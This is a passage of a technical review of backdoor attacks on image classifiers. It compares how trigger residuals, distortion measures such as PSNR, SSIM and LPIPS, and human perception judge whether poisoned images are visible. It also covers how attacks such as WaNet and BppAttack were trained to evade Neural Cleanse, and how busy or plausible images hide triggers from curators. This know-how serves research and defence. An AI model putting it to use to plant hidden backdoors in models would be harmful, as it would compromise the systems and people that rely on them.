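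FTrojan, described by Wang, Yao and colleagues in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, adds regular waves to an image's colour information. Like JPEG, it separates colour from brightness and divides the picture into blocks, here of 32×32 pixels. It then strengthens one medium and one fine wave pattern in each block, so the same tile repeats 49 times on a 224×224 image. The standard strength for small images is 30. At that strength, with the usual scaling of the transform, each wave changes a colour channel by at most about 1.9 grey levels before conversion back to red, green and blue. The paper shows the trigger multiplied by 5, 10 and 50, which makes its spread over the whole image visible.

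Colour filters multiply or shift whole channels. If a filter multiplies red values by 1.1, the residual is 0.1*x* in the red channel, so a value of 50 rises by 5 and a value of 200 by 20. This residual is a faint positive of the photograph, whereas a blend gives a negative. A filter that dims the picture by 10% gives −0.1*x*, the same residual as blending in a black rectangle at α = 0.1. These two methods can't be distinguished from the residual because they produce identical poisoned images.

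### Averaging residuals over many images

Averaging many residuals pixel by pixel helps to separate the trigger's part of the pattern from the photograph's, which a single residual can't do. Whatever is the same in every image remains in the average, while changes that are as often positive as negative largely cancel. If the image-specific part of a residual is typically 8 grey levels and varies independently between images, averaging 400 residuals reduces it to about 8/√400 = 0.4 grey levels.

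The researcher has to average signed differences, because absolute values can't cancel each other out. The table shows the expected results, ignoring clipping. In it, x̄ is the average of the clean images and *g* is a filter's multiplier.

| Trigger | Residual of one image | Average over many images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | *t* − *x* inside the patch | *t* − x̄ inside the patch |
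| Added stripes or fixed waves | The pattern | The same pattern |
| Blend | α(*t* − *x*) | α(*t* − x̄) |
| Colour filter | (*g* − 1)*x* | (*g* − 1)x̄ |
| Fixed warp | About ∇*x* · *M* | Average gradient · *M*, often near zero |
| Colour quantisation | Rounding error | Near zero for varied pixel values |
| Network-made noise | Differs between images | Near zero unless the noise has a common part |

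Averaging residuals across images can settle some disagreements about how an attack works. Zhang and colleagues describe FTrojan's trigger as "input-aware", meaning it depends on the image, while FTrojan's inventors write that it corresponds to fixed pixels with fixed values. The mathematics supports the inventors' description, because adding a constant to one frequency adds the same wave to the pixels of any image. The average residual should therefore show FTrojan's waves at almost full strength, with small losses from clipping and rounding.

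A blended trigger can mislead this test because its average residual contains a negative of x̄, the average clean image. For varied photographs, x̄ is nearly a featureless blur and has little effect. But if the dataset consists of aligned faces, x̄ looks like a face, and a faint face appears in the average residual even if the attacker blended in plain noise. Fitting a line at each pixel, as described above for finding α and *t*, removes this face.

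WaNet warps every image with the same fixed field, but its residuals tend to cancel when averaged, because edges fall in different places in different images and run from dark to light as often as from light to dark. An average near zero therefore doesn't prove that the attacker made a new trigger for each image. Some edges may remain visible in the average for closely cropped traffic signs, because their outlines overlap.

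Averaging residuals also works less well when a dataset contains several triggers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* lists attacks that use different patterns for the same target class, and Hou and colleagues tested up to ten triggers per class. If ten patterns appear equally often, each keeps a tenth of its strength in the average. A patch whose position varies between images fades even more. A 3×3 patch has 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image and covers a given pixel away from the border in 9 of them, so a change of 200 grey levels averages out to 2. Grouping similar residuals before averaging would help with the separate patterns, but less with the moving patch.

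A high gain can make leftover noise look like a pattern. At a gain of 50, the 0.4 grey levels of noise remaining in the example above are displayed as 20. A simple check is to average two halves of the images separately, since a real common pattern should appear in both averages.

Li and colleagues also tested image-specific triggers by computing the trigger noise for one test image and adding it to another. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it only fell from 100% to 98.1%. They suggest that the learned trigger generalises better on faces because faces are so alike. If so, the noise on different faces probably has a common component, and averaging the residuals of many faces would preserve it even though the method generates a new trigger for each picture.

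Hou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own attack, with one trigger for each of four target classes. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.9% to 23.5% on traffic signs. They conclude that the residuals are "sample-specific and unique". The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the classifier mostly ignores a residual moved to another image. The residuals could still share a pattern that the classifier doesn't use, which only averaging would reveal.

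### What was changed and what the model learned

Even a complete description of the residual doesn't show which part of the change the model responds to. Nguyen and Tran encountered this problem while developing WaNet. They first trained models in the ordinary way, on clean images and on warped images labelled with the target class. The models were accurate on clean images and the attack succeeded, so they seemed to have learned the warp.

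Nguyen and Tran then applied Neural Cleanse, a detection method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a trained model assign any image to a given class, and repeats this for every class. For the "airplane" class of CIFAR-10, a model without a backdoor required a large pattern shaped like an aeroplane, while the WaNet model required only a few scattered points. They concluded that the WaNet model had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself.

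Their solution was to add a third kind of training image, which they call "noise mode". Each image had a 10% chance of receiving the attacker's warp and the target label, and a 20% chance of receiving a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keeping its correct label. The remaining 70% stayed clean. Artefacts common to all warped images no longer predicted the target class, so the model had to recognise the attacker's particular warp. After this training, that warp still worked on nearly every CIFAR-10 image, while the model correctly classified 93.55% of images with a random warp. Neural Cleanse now found a pattern similar to the one it found for the clean model.

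An image with the attacker's warp has the same residual in both experiments. Its neat outlines suggest that the model learned a geometric distortion, but the models trained without noise mode had not. The evidence for this is indirect because it depends on the patterns Neural Cleanse found, though the scattered points also appeared on handwritten digits and traffic signs. On celebrity faces, the patterns were too small to interpret, even for clean models. Noise mode has remained part of the attack, and *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses it with the same three probabilities.

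In BppAttack, Wang and colleagues similarly compared two models trained with the same colour-reduction trigger, one in the usual way and the other with a method that discourages the model from relying on other small perturbations. Neural Cleanse flagged the first model but missed the second.

A model may barely learn the faintest triggers. One survey gives a 96.6% success rate on CIFAR-10 for hiding a trigger in the least significant bits. Zhang and colleagues measured 14.9% on the same dataset, but 97.3% on ImageNet. They trained their models on randomly transformed images, which may have destroyed such a fragile signal.

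A model may also respond to patterns that the attacker never used. *CEPA* (2024) estimates a trigger from the model by finding a small change for each of many clean images and averaging those changes. For a patch attack, the estimated trigger was in the same place as the real patch but looked different.

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) made working triggers without access to the original one. They computed large perturbations that fooled a noise-resistant version of the poisoned classifier, looked for conspicuous coloured regions in the resulting images, and made new patches by cropping out these regions or copying a representative colour. The new patches worked about as well as the original trigger, and sometimes better. The same procedure didn't break clean classifiers, so the weakness came from the poisoning.

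Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, extended this finding to blends, warps and input-aware triggers. They measured how the original trigger shifts a model's internal features on average and called this shift the backdoor direction. Then they computed a new perturbation for each image, changing no pixel by more than 32 grey levels, that pushed the features in the same direction and the answer towards the target class. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

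| Attack used in training | Success with the original trigger | Success with alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 100.0% |
| Input-aware | 88.3% | 92.4% |

These success rates alone don't prove that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Perturbations of this size can fool many ordinary classifiers, and a standard adversarial attack that didn't use the backdoor direction also succeeded 99.9% of the time on the BadNets model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they steer the perturbation along the backdoor direction. They provide better evidence by directly moving the model's internal features along that direction, which raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

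The alternative triggers also worked after attempts to repair the models. After one repair method, the original triggers worked only 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, but newly computed alternatives worked 74% to 87% of the time. A defender could therefore reconstruct the attacker's pattern perfectly from residuals, train the model to ignore it, and still leave much of the vulnerability in place.

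Karayalçin (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found a single internal direction controlling the backdoor in vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of small squares. When the trigger was a Hello Kitty cartoon blended into the whole picture, the early layers responded to different features in different squares, because each square contained a different piece of the cartoon. These responses combined into one signal only in later layers.

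## How is the size of a residual measured, and do the measures agree?

Because residual pictures are hard to compare between papers, researchers also measure the difference between a clean and a poisoned image numerically. They use several measures, each sensitive to different kinds of change, so a trigger can rank among the smallest on one and among the largest on another.

### Measures that use only the residual

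Let *r*ᵢ stand for the individual values in the residual and *n* for how many there are (3,072 in a 32×32 colour image). Five measures need nothing else:

- L1 = Σ|*r*ᵢ|, the total change
- L2 = √(Σ*r*ᵢ²), the square root of the total squared change
- L∞ = max|*r*ᵢ|, the largest single change
- MSE = (1/*n*)·Σ*r*ᵢ², the mean squared error
- PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB)

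MAX is the highest possible pixel value, which is 255 for 8-bit images and 1 for images rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unlike the other measures, PSNR is higher when the change is smaller, and it is infinite for identical images. Halving the change at every pixel raises PSNR by about 6 dB. On the 8-bit scale, 20 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 25.5 grey levels, 30 dB to about 8, and 40 dB to about 2.6.

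Suppose a greyscale 32×32 image has pixel values from 0 to 1. One trigger changes nine pixels by 0.8 each, like a small patch. Another changes all 1,024 pixels by 0.075 each, like a faint tint.

| Measure | Patch: nine pixels by 0.8 | Tint: every pixel by 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7.2 | 76.8 |
| L2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| L∞ | 0.8 | 0.075 |
| MSE | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| PSNR | 22.5 dB | 22.5 dB |

The patch's residual is about a tenth as large as the tint's by L1, but more than ten times as large by L∞. L2, MSE and PSNR give the two triggers identical scores. These three must agree because, for images of the same size, they express the same quantity on different scales.

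These five measures also ignore position. Scattering the nine changed pixels across the image would leave every score in the table as it is.

L1 and L2 grow with the size of the image, while MSE and PSNR are averages. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L1 of 24.6 for BppAttack's colour reduction on 32×32 images and 151 on 80×80 images, but its PSNR stayed at about 40.5 dB. DFBA's fixed-size patch had an L1 of 13.5 at both sizes, while its PSNR rose from 25.3 to 33.1 dB.

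The scale of the pixel values matters too. If a program sets MAX to 255 for an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, it reports a PSNR 48 dB too high.

### Measures that also use the image

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM because two images with the same mean squared error can differ greatly in how good they look. SSIM compares a small window *x* of the clean image with the same window *y* of the altered one:

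SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The factors with C₁ compare brightness, and those with C₂ compare contrast and pattern together. The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, keep the formula stable when a window is very dark or very flat. The window is 11×11 pixels, weighted towards its centre. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the average over all positions is the image's score. Identical images score 1, and the score can fall below 0 where the pattern reverses.

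The residual alone is not enough to calculate SSIM, because the same change gives different scores on different backgrounds. A tint that adds 19 grey levels everywhere gives an SSIM of 0.99 in a window with an average brightness of 128, but 0.81 in a dark window with an average of 20. Texture also affects the score. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels gives about 0.73 in a nearly flat window (standard deviation 2) and 0.99 in a strongly textured one (standard deviation 40).

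The position of a patch also affects the score. In a 32×32 image, a 3×3 patch in the corner overlaps 9 of the 484 windows that fit inside the image, while the same patch in the centre overlaps 169. A corner patch can therefore score close to 1 however bright it is.

To show how far SSIM departs from squared error, Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform change in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression. They then took a noisy version of the photograph and searched for the highest and lowest SSIM they could reach without changing the MSE, which were 0.93 and −0.54.

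"Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity" tested SSIM against people's ratings of the quality of 344 compressed photographs, not against whether people could see a change. It notes that the contrast-stretched image of boats is easy to tell from the original, even though its SSIM score is 0.92.

LPIPS replaces pixels with the internal features of a neural network that somebody has already trained to recognise images. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives the formula

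LPIPS = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 *w*ₗ·‖*ŷ*ₗ − *ŷ*₀ₗ‖²

LPIPS passes both images through a neural network. At each chosen layer *l*, the network produces a grid of Hₗ×Wₗ positions with a list of feature values at each one. LPIPS scales each list to unit length, subtracts one image's lists from the other's, squares and weights the differences, averages them over the grid, and adds up the layers. Identical images score 0. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) chooses LPIPS to judge triggers for image-restoration models because people may see a difference between two images whose pixel values are very close.

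An LPIPS score depends on the network used to compute it. *I2I Backdoor* uses VGG, while Tajalli and colleagues use AlexNet, so an LPIPS of 0.05 in one paper isn't equivalent to 0.05 in the other.

Some papers also report scores that don't compare each poisoned image with its original. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard collection of attacks and defences, reports two such scores, FID and BRISQUE, alongside SSIM. FID compares the poisoned images as a group with clean images of the target class. BRISQUE rates the quality of a single image without a reference.

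### Ten attacks on the same measures

Tajalli and colleagues applied ten measures to ten attacks on four datasets, in a study that also covers traces inside the trained models. They used the measures above, except FID and BRISQUE, and added three others: a perceptual hash, which compares short fingerprints of the images; the angle between colour values; and the change in a reference classifier's response to the image.

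The table shows six of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Grond adds a computed perturbation to correctly labelled images, DFST applies a style filter, and DFBA edits a trained model so that it responds to a patch.

| Attack | L1 | L∞ | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 13.2 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| DFBA (patch) | 13.5 | 0.844 | 25.3 | 0.992 | 0.0017 |
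| WaNet (warp) | 46.5 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| Grond (perturbation) | 87.6 | 0.035 | 30.7 | 0.934 | 0.0029 |
| Blend (faint picture) | 230 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| DFST (style filter) | 487 | 0.489 | 14.0 | 0.719 | 0.165 |

BadNets and Blend resemble the patch and the tint in the worked example. Compared with Blend, the BadNets change is about 17 times smaller on L1 and four times larger on L∞, and its PSNR is almost 5 dB higher. If *k* values all change by the same amount, (L1/L2)² equals *k*, so we can use it to estimate roughly how many values a trigger alters. BadNets has an L2 score of 2.84, which gives about 22 of the 3,072 values, and Blend has a score of 4.92, which gives nearly 2,200.

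BppAttack, which isn't in the table, changed the images least overall. Its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 40.5 dB, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.4 grey levels, compared with nearly 7 for WaNet. On the other three datasets, BppAttack's largest change was about five grey levels.

Other pairs of attacks are harder to rank. Grond scores better than BadNets on L∞, PSNR and LPIPS, but worse on L1 and SSIM. An author could therefore present either attack as the less visible one by choosing the measure.

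To find out how often such conflicts arise, Tajalli and colleagues oriented every measure so that a larger value meant a larger change, then compared how each pair of measures ranked the attacks. A rank correlation of +1 means that two measures put the attacks in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. Within a dataset, the correlation averaged +0.69. Some of this agreement is automatic, since PSNR is calculated from MSE. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only ten attacks. With the datasets pooled, the average was +0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.80).

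L∞ is the main exception. It depends only on the largest change to any single value, so a patch that turns a few dark pixels white gets nearly the worst possible score, while a warp or a blend spreads its change thinly and scores well. The other measures add up or average changes over the whole image, so a small patch has little effect on them. For the six attacks in the table, the rank correlation between L1 and L∞ is −0.43.

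The patches also show why a fixed PSNR is an unreliable threshold for invisibility. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, aimed for 30 dB because most earlier attacks with invisible triggers had reported PSNRs of 26 to 34 dB. DFBA's patch scores 31.3 dB on the 64×64 images of Tiny-ImageNet, although its largest change averages 0.87, most of the way from black to white.

### Which images to measure

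When an attack uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training, its training and test images can get very different scores. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, has a PSNR of 24.2 dB on its CIFAR-10 training images and 14.9 dB on its test images. Its largest pixel change triples, from 16 grey levels in training to 48 at test time.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PSNR, training images | PSNR, run-time images |
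|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 24.2 dB | 14.9 dB |
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 dB | 18.2 dB |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 dB | 20.9 dB |

The ranking of two triggers can depend on whether a researcher measures the training images or the run-time images. Adap-Patch looks fainter than BadNets (25.8 dB) in the training images but much stronger in the run-time images. The order of Narcissus and Blend (21.0 dB) reverses in the same way.

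The attack success rate always comes from run-time images. Narcissus's success rate of nearly 100% therefore belongs to the trigger at 14.9 dB, which is the one the operator would face. A paper that prints that rate next to 24.2 dB is describing two different triggers.

### Scores from different papers

*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares eight triggers for attacks on image encoders, networks that learn general features from unlabelled pictures. It reports a PSNR of 15.3 dB for WaNet, whereas Tajalli and colleagues found 31.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and at least 26.6 dB on every dataset. A score of 15.3 dB implies changes more than six times as large as a score of 31.5 dB. A different warp strength or pixel scale could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a new attack with 25 dB would score better than WaNet does in the first paper but worse than it does in the second.

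Researchers also train triggers to do well on the measures they later report. DSBA's training penalises a low SSIM, a large L2 and a change in VGG features. Its trigger came first on SSIM, PSNR and two other measures, though an earlier attack called CTRL had a better LPIPS (0.0006 against 0.0042). Without the penalty on SSIM and L2, the trigger's SSIM fell from 0.99 to 0.29. A high score on a measure that the attacker optimised is weak evidence of invisibility, because one measure can improve while another does not, just as the boat photograph could reach an SSIM of 0.93 with its squared error unchanged.

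The IU attack trains its triggers to reach a chosen PSNR. A better PSNR can come with worse scores on the other measures. At a target of 26 dB, IU's PSNR was 7 dB better than that of Univ, an older attack with a blended trigger, but its SSIM (0.69 against 0.82) and LPIPS (0.41 against 0.30) were worse. IU beat Univ on all three measures only at targets of 30 dB or higher.

### Fainter triggers and attack success

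Lin and colleagues also measured how making a trigger fainter affects the attack's success rate. IU plants a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A neural network designs all the triggers together, linking similar classes so that their triggers reinforce one another. The attacker poisons 0.62% of the training images, about eight per class. The researchers varied the PSNR target and tried designing the triggers without the links.

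| PSNR target | Success rate with links | Success rate without links |
|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 dB | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 dB | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 dB | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 dB | 82.0% | 1.1% |

Raising the PSNR from 26 to 34 dB shrinks the typical pixel change from about 13 grey levels to 5. This lowers the attack success rate by 11 percentage points with the links and makes the attack fail without them. The version with the best visibility score in the right-hand column is therefore also the least effective.

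Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, found the same trade-off in vision transformers, measuring visibility by the L2 norm. They planted a patch in one square of the image and tested it in neighbouring squares, where stronger patches worked better than weaker ones. They recovered most of the lost effect by alternately adjusting the trigger and the model during training, and reported an average success rate of 99.1% across all positions.

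Across different attacks, however, Tajalli and colleagues found almost no trade-off between success and the size of the change to the image, because BppAttack and DFBA combined the smallest changes with success rates close to 100%. Removing the penalty that kept DSBA's trigger faint also barely changed its success rate, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. In all of these attacks the attacker controls the training or edits the model, whereas an IU attacker can only supply data. A faint trigger may therefore lower the success rate mainly when the attacker can't help the model to learn it.

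Even when the attacker controls training, a faint trigger can require more poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues used 2% as their lower poisoning rate for WaNet and BppAttack, instead of the usual 0.3%, because models have difficulty learning such triggers from few examples. On Tiny-ImageNet they kept 0.3%, and BppAttack succeeded 4.7% of the time at that rate, compared with 98.4% when 5% of the images were poisoned. The trigger was the same in both cases, with a PSNR of 40.6 dB.

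## Why can a large change go unnoticed and a small one be noticed?

A trigger can be obvious in one picture and invisible in another, even when the residual is the same in both. Its visibility depends on how fine the pattern is, what lies behind it, which colours it changes, how large the image looks to the viewer and what the viewer expects to see.

### The smallest change that people notice

Vision scientists call the smallest change a viewer can detect the just noticeable difference. If a measure of residual size matched human vision, every kind of change would become noticeable at the same score. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, using photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from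 the original. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed the attention checks.

In the panda image, the median participant noticed scattered dots when the total change (L1) reached 8,928 grey levels, and noise from an adversarial attack when it reached 1,068,581, about 120 times as much. The dots changed 96 pixels by 31 grey levels in each colour channel, while the noise changed the values across the whole image by an average of only 4.

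The L2 score at which people noticed a change also depended on the kind of change. On the macaw, they noticed another kind of adversarial noise at an L2 of about 1,049, but a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at about 4,402. These thresholds correspond to PSNRs of 42.0 and 29.5 dB. Lin and colleagues chose a target of 30 dB for their IU attack. At that PSNR, the noise would be well above the level people noticed, while the shift towards grey would be barely visible.

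The position of the changed pixels also affected whether people noticed them, although PSNR doesn't depend on it. When the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph were changed, people noticed a change of 37 grey levels if the pixels were around the eyes, but needed 62 if they were scattered. Sharp boundaries also seemed to make a change easier to notice. On the panda, people noticed a change of 6 grey levels in a central square, but needed 9.5 when the whole picture changed. The whole-picture change was about 14 times larger in total, but it had no edge inside the picture.

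SSIM and distances between a neural network's features also failed to give a constant threshold. The 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes, came closest, but its scores still varied considerably.

Newer measures can still differ from human judgment. *JLD* (2026) reports a small study in which ten people compared distorted images in 40 trials, chosen because perceptual measures gave conflicting results for them. DISTS, a measure based on a neural network, matched the majority in 14 of 26 decisions, about what guessing would achieve. This selection made the cases unusually hard, so the result doesn't show how DISTS performs on ordinary images. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, treats a low LPIPS for its altered images as evidence of less measured distortion, but not as evidence that people can't see the change.

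### Fine detail, viewing distance and magnification

People see some sizes of pattern better than others. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* gives the boundary between sand and water on a beach as an example of coarse information, and the pole of a distant parasol as one of fine detail. Researchers use stripes to measure how well people see each size. The spatial frequency of the stripes, in cycles per degree, is the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the viewer's field of vision. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the lowest contrast at which someone can detect the stripes.

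*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the highest sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, with lower sensitivity to both coarser and finer patterns. *Beauty and the beholder* gives individual peaks from 2 to 6 cycles per degree, with sensitivity falling more steeply for finer patterns than for coarser ones.

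These frequencies depend on the viewer's distance from the screen, so the same image file can hide a pattern or reveal it. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses this formula for sensitivity at *ω* cycles per degree:

H(*ω*) = (0.31 + 0.69*ω*)·e^(−0.29*ω*)

The formula's value peaks at about 1 when *ω* is 3. The table applies the formula to two triggers on a 32×32 image, one that lightens and darkens alternate columns of pixels and one with six broad stripes across the picture. The calculation uses 60 screen pixels per degree of visual angle, roughly the figure for someone watching a full-HD television from three screen heights away.

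| Magnification | Alternate columns: cycles per degree | Relative sensitivity | Six stripes: cycles per degree | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 30 | 0.4% | 11.3 | 31% |
| 2× | 15 | 14% | 5.6 | 82% |
| 4× | 7.5 | 62% | 2.8 | 100% |
| 8× | 3.8 | 98% | 1.4 | 85% |
| 16× | 1.9 | 93% | 0.7 | 65% |

At actual size, the fine columns are practically invisible. Enlarging the image eight times brings them close to the stripe width the eye is most sensitive to, while the broad stripes are already past it. Doubling the viewing distance cancels a doubling in magnification. These figures are approximate, because the formula describes smooth stripes on a plain background and enlarged pixels have sharp edges. Even so, a claim that people can't see a trigger in a CIFAR-10 image means little without the display size and viewing distance.

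The formula also helps explain why dithering hides BppAttack's colour reduction. Dithering replaces broad bands with fine speckle, which is harder to see at normal size, though zooming in makes it somewhat easier to see.

PSNR gives fine and coarse patterns of equal strength the same score, so it can't show which is easier to see. SSIM's score depends on the pattern's size, but Hammou and colleagues found that it responds most strongly to the finest detail, which people don't see well.

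### The same pattern on a wall and in foliage

Suppose a trigger adds faint stripes that raise and lower the brightness by 6 grey levels. On a plain, off-white wall, the stripes are the only pattern and may be easy to see. In a photograph of foliage, neighbouring pixels may differ by 50 grey levels or more, so the stripes disappear among the leaves. Subtracting the original image removes the wall and the leaves, so the residual is the same in both cases, apart from rounding and clipping.

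A background can make a pattern harder to see, an effect called masking. It is strongest when the background resembles the pattern. *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1* gives the example of a faint striped target that is easy to see on uniform grey but hard to see on a background with stripes in the same direction. Camouflage works in the same way. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler, 2023) summarises earlier experiments with the rule that the contrast needed to detect a target is proportional to the product of the background's brightness, its contrast and its similarity to the target. If the similarity stays the same, a background that is twice as bright and has three times the contrast makes the contrast needed six times higher.

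A pattern can still stand out against a similar background. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports that people were best at detecting the targets that most resembled their surroundings, and attributes this to alignment. When the target's light and dark parts line up with those of the background, they can increase the local contrast and make the target easier to see. Shifting the alignment alone could make a target easy to see or undetectable. A fixed striped trigger will line up differently with each photograph, so it may be visible in some poisoned images even if it is hidden in most.

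### Grading poisoned images by GMSD

In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used masking to choose which training images to poison. They ranked candidates by gradient magnitude similarity deviation (GMSD), which compares the edges in an image's clean and poisoned versions.

The calculation starts with the gradient magnitude at each pixel, a measure of how steeply the brightness changes there. If this is *m*₁ in the clean image and *m*₂ in the poisoned one, their similarity is

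GMS = (2*m*₁*m*₂ + *c*) / (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + *c*)

where *c* is a small constant that keeps the formula stable. GMSD is the standard deviation of these values over the whole image, so it is 0 if every pixel has the same similarity and rises when some areas change much more than others.

With *c* = 170, if a trigger raises the gradient by 20 on a blank wall, the gradient goes from 0 to 20 and the similarity is 0.30. In foliage, the same increase might take the gradient from 60 to 80, and the similarity is 0.96. The same added edge therefore lowers the similarity much more on the wall.

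Wu and colleagues examined photographs with a Hello Kitty cartoon blended into them. They judged the cartoon well hidden in pictures with complex backgrounds and GMSD scores of 0.027 to 0.080, but easy to see in pictures with plain white backgrounds and scores of 0.471 to 0.500. The higher scores are at the top of the scale, since values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. At the attack's usual opacity of 20%, the edge between a black line and a white area in the cartoon adds a step of 51 grey levels to any plain background, so a high score on white is unsurprising.

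The evidence that the cartoon can be hidden is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The researchers judged visibility themselves and compared only the two ends of the ranking, so it is unclear where between 0.08 and 0.47 an ordinary viewer would begin to notice the cartoon. For small patches, Wu and colleagues preferred mean squared error to GMSD because it finds images that already resemble the patch where it will be placed, such as images with a dark corner for a black square.

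Tests by Hammou and colleagues also raise doubts about how well GMSD models masking. The researchers compared 34 measures' scores with human detection thresholds on plain, striped and noisy backgrounds. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that a measure's scores rose in step with how far the pattern was above the human threshold.

| Measure | Plain background | Striped background | Noisy background |
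|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GMSD | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

LPIPS tracked the effect of masking much better than GMSD did, but it was no better than GMSD on plain backgrounds. The tests used artificial patterns, so the ranking might differ for cartoons blended into photographs.

Choosing busy pictures helps an attacker get poisoned images past a curator. It helps less against an operator, because the attacker may have little control over what the camera captures behind the trigger at run time.

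### Changes in colour

The eye is also more sensitive to brightness in some colours than in others. Wu and colleagues cite the standard luminance formula, 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*, in which green counts about ten times as much as blue. The formula applies to light intensities, not directly to stored pixel values, so it is only a rough guide to grey levels. But a residual of 10 in the blue channel is usually harder to see than one of 10 in the green.

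The researchers tested this with a version of BppAttack that rounds only one channel, in steps of about 32 grey levels instead of the usual 8. The pixel changes are similar in size in every channel, but the researchers classed the trigger as stealthy only in blue, again by their own visual judgement. The blue version also had the lowest attack success rate, at 68.6%, compared with 72.2% for green and 84.1% for red.

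Sen and colleagues found a related effect in the panda experiment. They changed 288 values each time, either the red values of 288 scattered pixels or all three colour values of 96 pixels. People noticed the red dots at a change of 57.5 grey levels and the three-colour changes at 31, even though the red dots covered three times as many pixels.

### Looking plausible without matching the original

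So far, we have considered whether people can see a difference from the original, which is a question of fidelity. Residuals, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and GMSD also measure fidelity, and all of them require the clean image. A curator who has never seen the original can only judge whether the picture looks plausible. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has this limitation, because participants could look back at the unchanged photograph at any time.

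A plausible image can have a large residual. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) shift the colour of every pixel by the same amount, so the trigger looks like a change of lighting or camera settings. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on ImageNet. The residual, which they magnify by only 1.5, covers the entire picture. They call the shift "imperceptible to the defender who has no knowledge of the original image", but also write that the triggered and original images have "two extremely different color styles" when explaining why the attack survives random colour changes during training. These statements can both be true because an image can look plausible on its own without being faithful to the original.

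PSNR can overstate how visible a uniform colour shift is, and GMSD can understate it. Adding 20 grey levels to one channel gives a PSNR of 26.9 dB, close to the 25.8 dB that Tajalli and colleagues measured for a conspicuous BadNets patch. If a shift adds the same amount to every pixel and no values clip, all the gradients stay the same, so GMSD is 0, its best possible score, even if the picture has turned bright orange.

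Jiang and colleagues distinguish invisible triggers, which must stay close to the original image, from natural ones, which only have to look normal. Yet they enforce naturalness with limits on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which keep the color shift small. Their example pictures do look less realistic without these limits. But the limits would also rule out a large shift that looked like evening light, and might allow a smaller one that gave a face an unhealthy green tint.

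An added object can be plausible too. If a pair of dark glasses covers a tenth of a portrait and darkens those pixels by 150 grey levels, the PSNR is only 14.6 dB and the residual is a bright shape in the middle of the face. Everyone can see the glasses, but few people would find them suspicious. The same glasses on a stop sign would have a similar residual but would look absurd.

### A sign that is not quite round

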